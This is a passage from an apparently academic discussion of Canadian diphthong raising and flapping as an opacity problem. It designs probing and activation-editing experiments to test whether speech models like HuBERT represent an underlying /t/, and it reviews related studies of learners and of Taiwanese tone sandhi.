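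Joos argued that if a hidden /t/ shaped the vowel in *writing*, it should also shape the vowel in *betting*. But *betting* has the same vowel as *bedding*, even though the vowels of *bet* and *bed* differ slightly. The argument isn't decisive, because raising could apply before flapping and the adjustment of other vowels after it.

In the Mississippi dialect that Moreton describes, partly from his own judgements, speakers apply raising to loanwords and invented words, as expected if raising is a rule. But they must also store some of the vowels, because *tiger* and *Tigris* have the raised vowel before a voiced [g], while *Geiger* and *migrant* do not.

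A third account comes from Fort Wayne, Indiana, where raising is recent. In *Unlocking the Mystery of Dialect B*, Davis, Berkson and Strickler had 27 people read a list of 93 words three times. Eight of them raised the vowel in both *write* and *writing*, but six of those eight did not raise it consistently in words like *Nike* and *bison*, where the next consonant is voiceless on any analysis. A general raising rule should have affected *Nike* before *writing*. These speakers may be carrying the vowel of *write* over into *writing*, which requires neither a hidden /t/ at the flap nor a new phoneme. A test on a speech model should therefore include words like *mitre*, which have no shorter related word to supply the vowel.

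### Choosing the training data

The model should learn from untranscribed speech, since English spelling would supply the *t* of *writer*. The speakers in the recordings should all raise the vowel in *mitre* and *Nike* as well as in *writing*, because mixing dialects could spoil the experiment. *Transparent /aɪ/-raising as a contact phenomenon* describes a 2020 model of child language learning in which some children who hear both raising and non-raising speakers learn to raise the vowel in *write* but not in *writer*. A network trained on a mixture of Canadian and other North American recordings might do the same.

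A second network, with the same architecture and amount of audio, should be trained on speech from speakers who flap but do not raise. This control network can still distinguish [ʌɪ] from [aɪ], and a probe can still find that difference in its hidden states, but its training gives it less basis for using the difference as evidence about the next consonant. Similarly, Strickler, in *Within-speaker perception and production of dialectal /aɪ/-raising*, found that Fort Wayne speakers who don't raise identify words with a raised vowel before a flap less consistently than those who do.

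Test recordings could also come from Fort Wayne, where neighbours have different patterns. Some speakers had no raising. Nine raised the vowel in *write* but not in *writing*, like the speakers of Joos's doubtful second dialect. But seven of the nine did not raise it in any two-syllable word, so they are not simply applying flapping before raising. Davis and colleagues regard these speakers' pattern as an early stage of the ordinary one. The usual criterion for raising is a difference of at least 60 hertz in the first formant, a resonance that gets lower as the tongue rises.

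### Exchanging vowels and flaps

The flap itself may keep a trace of its voicing. To check, a researcher cuts recordings of *writer* and *rider* at the start of the flap, then joins each vowel to each flap. When the vowel and flap come from the same word, they should be taken from separate recordings of it, so that every item contains a join. If a probe's output depends on the flap, there is an acoustic trace. If it depends on the vowel, the network may be copying the vowel, but it may also have inferred an underlying /t/ from it, since the vowel is the only evidence for /t/ when *writer* is presented in isolation.

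A test that manipulates raising has to change the whole diphthong, not just its height. Idsardi made the vowel in his own *about* sound unraised by doubling every pitch period, which lengthened the vowel and slowed its movement.

Words without a partner are more informative. English has *spider* but no *spiter*. If the researcher gives *spider* a raised vowel, a probe that relies on the vowel should predict /t/, while one that relies on recognising the word should predict /d/. The speaker must normally pronounce *spider* with the low vowel, and the exceptions in Mississippi show that this can't be assumed.

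Those exceptions can be used to check the voicing measurement. Choi and colleagues recommend computing a voicing direction from several pairs of consonants. The [g] of *tiger* and the [g] of *Geiger* should have similar values along that direction. If the [g] of *tiger* is closer to [k], the raised vowel is affecting the measurement.

### Transfer probes and invented words

A transfer probe needs training examples in which the preceding vowel does not indicate voicing. Clear [t] and [d] at the start of a stressed syllable, as in *attack* and *adopt*, are suitable. The researcher then tests the probe on flaps in invented words such as *thriter* and *thrider*, whose diphthongs come from other words. Because flaps are voiced, the probe may classify all of them as /d/, so the score should compare how it ranks them from most /t/-like to most /d/-like.

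This probe could still pick up information from the vowel, but invented words with a different vowel avoid the problem. One input contains "to smet", with a clear [t], followed by [smɛɾɚ]. The other contains "to smed", followed by the same recording of [smɛɾɚ]. If the network represents the flap differently in the two inputs, the difference has to come from the earlier verb.

The four explanations make these predictions for a network trained on a raising dialect, unless the row says otherwise:

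| Test | Underlying voicing | Vowel reading | Stored words | No representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, flaps in familiar words | Success | Success | Success | Chance |
| Ordinary probe, *spider* with a raised vowel | /t/ or /d/, depending on which evidence wins | /t/ | /d/ | Chance |
| Transfer probe, *thriter* and *thrider* | Success | Chance, unless the vowel leaks into the probe | Chance | Chance |
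| The same transfer test on the control network | Much weaker than in the raising network | Same result as in the raising network | Chance | Chance |
| Transfer probe, [smɛɾɚ] after *smet* or *smed* | Answer follows the verb | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Voicing changed at the flap, diphthong masked | Predicted vowel changes | No change | No change | No change |

Vowel reading and stored words are both cases where the representation is absent. The last column covers the case where the flap's hidden states contain no usable information about the lost voicing from any source.

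This example uses invented numbers for the *smetter* row. A researcher makes 200 sets of invented words, each with its own verb pair and flapped form. In 144 sets (72%, against 50% expected by chance), the probe rates the flap as more like /t/ after the verb with [t] than after the verb with [d]. But any earlier [t] might have this effect on any later flap in the network. To check, the researcher follows the verb with an unrelated word in another 200 sets, such as [zɪɾɚ] after *smet*, and finds the same effect in 120 (60%).

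The difference is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.72 × 0.28/200 + 0.60 × 0.40/200) = 0.047

or 4.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Ten of the 22 points above chance come from copying that ignores which word is which. The other 12 depend on the flapped word resembling the verb. Had both figures been 60%, the first result would have been no evidence of an underlying form.

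Even the 12 points might come from a network that copies the [t] from the earlier, similar-sounding word without using that information.

### Changing the voicing at the flap

In *writer*, the choice of vowel should depend on the voicing distinction lost in flapping, and a network like HuBERT has to predict that diphthong whenever it is masked.

Two checks are needed before the flap test. First, raised and low diphthongs must tend to get different group labels, because HuBERT is trained to predict those labels and would otherwise not be trained to learn the pattern. Second, in invented words, HuBERT must predict the raised vowel before a clear [t] and the low one before a clear [d]. If it fails this second check, it hasn't learned raising, and testing it on flaps would be pointless.

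The researcher computes the direction for the edit from the *smetter* recordings by subtracting the average hidden state of the flap after verbs like *smed* from the average after verbs like *smet*. Each pair shares one recording, so the direction cannot reflect a difference in the recorded vowel or flap, whereas one taken from *writer* and *rider* would. The researcher then adds the direction to the flap's hidden state in a new invented word, [θr_ɾɚ], which has its diphthong masked and no verb before it. The edit has to happen at a layer early enough for later layers to carry its effect back to the masked frames.

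If the edit makes the raised vowel more likely, the lost voicing affects the network's vowel prediction. The researcher should also check that the network still predicts a flap. If it now predicts a [t], the edit has changed audible voicing, and ordinary raising before a voiceless sound would explain the vowel.

A network should not respond to the edit if it learned the raised diphthong as a separate phoneme or copied the vowel of *write* into *writing*. The experiment could therefore distinguish between accounts of the network that predict the same ordinary pronunciations, but it would not show what Canadian speakers store.

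### How a simple learner fails

The failed runs in the simulations by Nazarov and Pater give some idea of what makes the opaque pattern hard to learn. In both their word grammar and their phrase grammar, a candidate's probability is proportional to exp(−penalty), where the penalty adds up the weights of the constraints it violates. In one successful run, the candidates for *mitre* had these penalties:

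| Candidate | Word grammar, from /maɪtɚ/ | Phrase grammar, from *mʌɪtɚ* |
|---|---|---|
| maɪtɚ | 11.13 | 12.93 |
| maɪɾɚ | 10.44 | 6.81 |
| mʌɪtɚ | 5.02 | 6.12 |
| mʌɪɾɚ | 15.46 | 0 |

The word grammar raises the vowel and keeps the [t], and the phrase grammar then turns the [t] into a flap. A single grammar with these constraints cannot do both, because a low vowel before a flap violates no constraint, so raising it only adds a penalty.

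Learning fails when the word grammar starts out wrong. If it flaps the consonant and leaves the vowel low, the phrase grammar preserves the wrong vowel. The quickest way to reduce the error is to lower the weight that preserves the vowel in the phrase grammar. In Nazarov and Pater's example, lowering that weight from 6.28 to 0 cuts the error from 5.87 to 1.39, where 0 is a perfect match. But the phrase grammar then produces each vowel half the time, so improving the word grammar can't change the output. Nazarov and Pater call this the bottleneck effect. In all the failed runs on the opaque pattern, *mitre* and *cider* ended up with the same mixture of vowels.

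Adding only *life* to *mitre* and *cider* raised the number of successful runs from 51 to 61, while adding only *lie for* raised it to 87. The low vowel in *lie for* is evidence to the learner that the phrase grammar preserves vowels. Speech models should probably also learn from whole sentences, since lists of single words contain no such phrases.

Nazarov and Pater's learner is only partly comparable to a speech network. They acknowledge that their constraints cannot represent the opaque pattern as a contrast between two vowels, whereas a speech network can, and nothing in its training penalises that solution. The network might therefore predict every vowel correctly where their learner got stuck, without representing an underlying /t/.

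### Do people extend opaque patterns?

A network that fails on *thriter* may not differ much from people. Mayer (2023) notes that studies have found both productive and unproductive opacity, and the Polish speakers described earlier did not extend vowel raising to invented words.

The tones of Taiwanese Hokkien provide a more detailed case. Linguists write them as pitch levels from 1 (low) to 5 (high), so 51 falls from top to bottom. Away from the end of a phrase, four tones replace each other in a circle:

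51 → 55 → 33 → 21 → 51

The circle is opaque because each change creates a tone that another change should remove. For example, 55 becomes 33, yet 55 still occurs in the same position because 51 becomes 55. A fifth tone, the rising 24, also becomes 33, and no rising tone remains in that position.

Zhang, Lai and Sailor (2011), in *Modeling Taiwanese speakers' knowledge of tone sandhi in reduplication*, analysed twelve speakers who heard single syllables and doubled them, as Taiwanese does to turn 'wet' into 'somewhat wet'. The tone circle has no exceptions in the language, but for syllables that speakers do not normally double, including invented ones, the rate of expected answers for tones in the circle ranged from 20% to 90%. Speakers did significantly worse on invented syllables than on real ones. But they avoided the rising tone in the first syllable 95.7% of the time, changing it to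 another tone.

In many errors, speakers used a melody that exists in the language but belongs to a different tone. For example, a speaker who heard a syllable with tone 51 might answer 51–21, which is correct for a syllable with tone 21. These speakers knew which melodies the language allows, but not always which underlying tone each one goes with. A network could similarly learn that English allows both [ʌɪɾ] and [aɪɾ] without learning that the first goes with an underlying /t/.

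Opacity may not explain all of the difficulty. The change from 51 to 55 is one of the least productive, but it also lengthens a tone in a position where syllables are short. Zhang and colleagues think that this lengthening and the frequency of the tones both affected the answers.

Farris-Trimble and Tessier (2019), in *The effect of allophonic processes on word recognition*, tracked the eyes of English speakers who have raising in their own speech. The listeners were slower to look at the right word when it had undergone raising or flapping, which the researchers take as a sign that listeners work back to a more abstract form. That would fit an underlying /t/, but the delay might also come from finding the related word *write*. Neither explanation is enough to predict how Canadians would treat *thriter*, so a study of a speech model should test Canadians on the same invented words and judge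 the model against their answers.

### A counterfeeding version

In a counterfeeding pattern, the sign of the lost sound is that an expected change does not happen. Mielke and colleagues give an example from Sea Dayak, a language of Borneo in which vowels are normally nasal after a nasal consonant. A word for a flowering plant can be pronounced [ramboʔ] or [ramoʔ], and its [o] stays oral even when the speaker drops the [b] and the vowel directly follows [m].

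The dropped [b] has no frames of its own, so a probe would have to look for it in the [m] or at the start of the vowel. An oral vowel is also ambiguous evidence, because a network that never learned nasalisation would predict oral vowels everywhere. The researcher must first show that the network predicts nasal vowels after a plain [m] in new words. Even then, the network might have stored [ramoʔ] as an exception.

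With an invented word, the network can't rely on a stored exception. It hears [tamboʔ] with noise over the [o], then [tam_ʔ] with the vowel masked. If it retains the lost [b], it should predict an oral vowel, and erasing the information about the [b] from the frames of the [m] in the second form should make the prediction nasal. Removing the hidden consonant's influence undoes the vowel's raising in *writer*, whereas here it should allow the vowel to become nasal.
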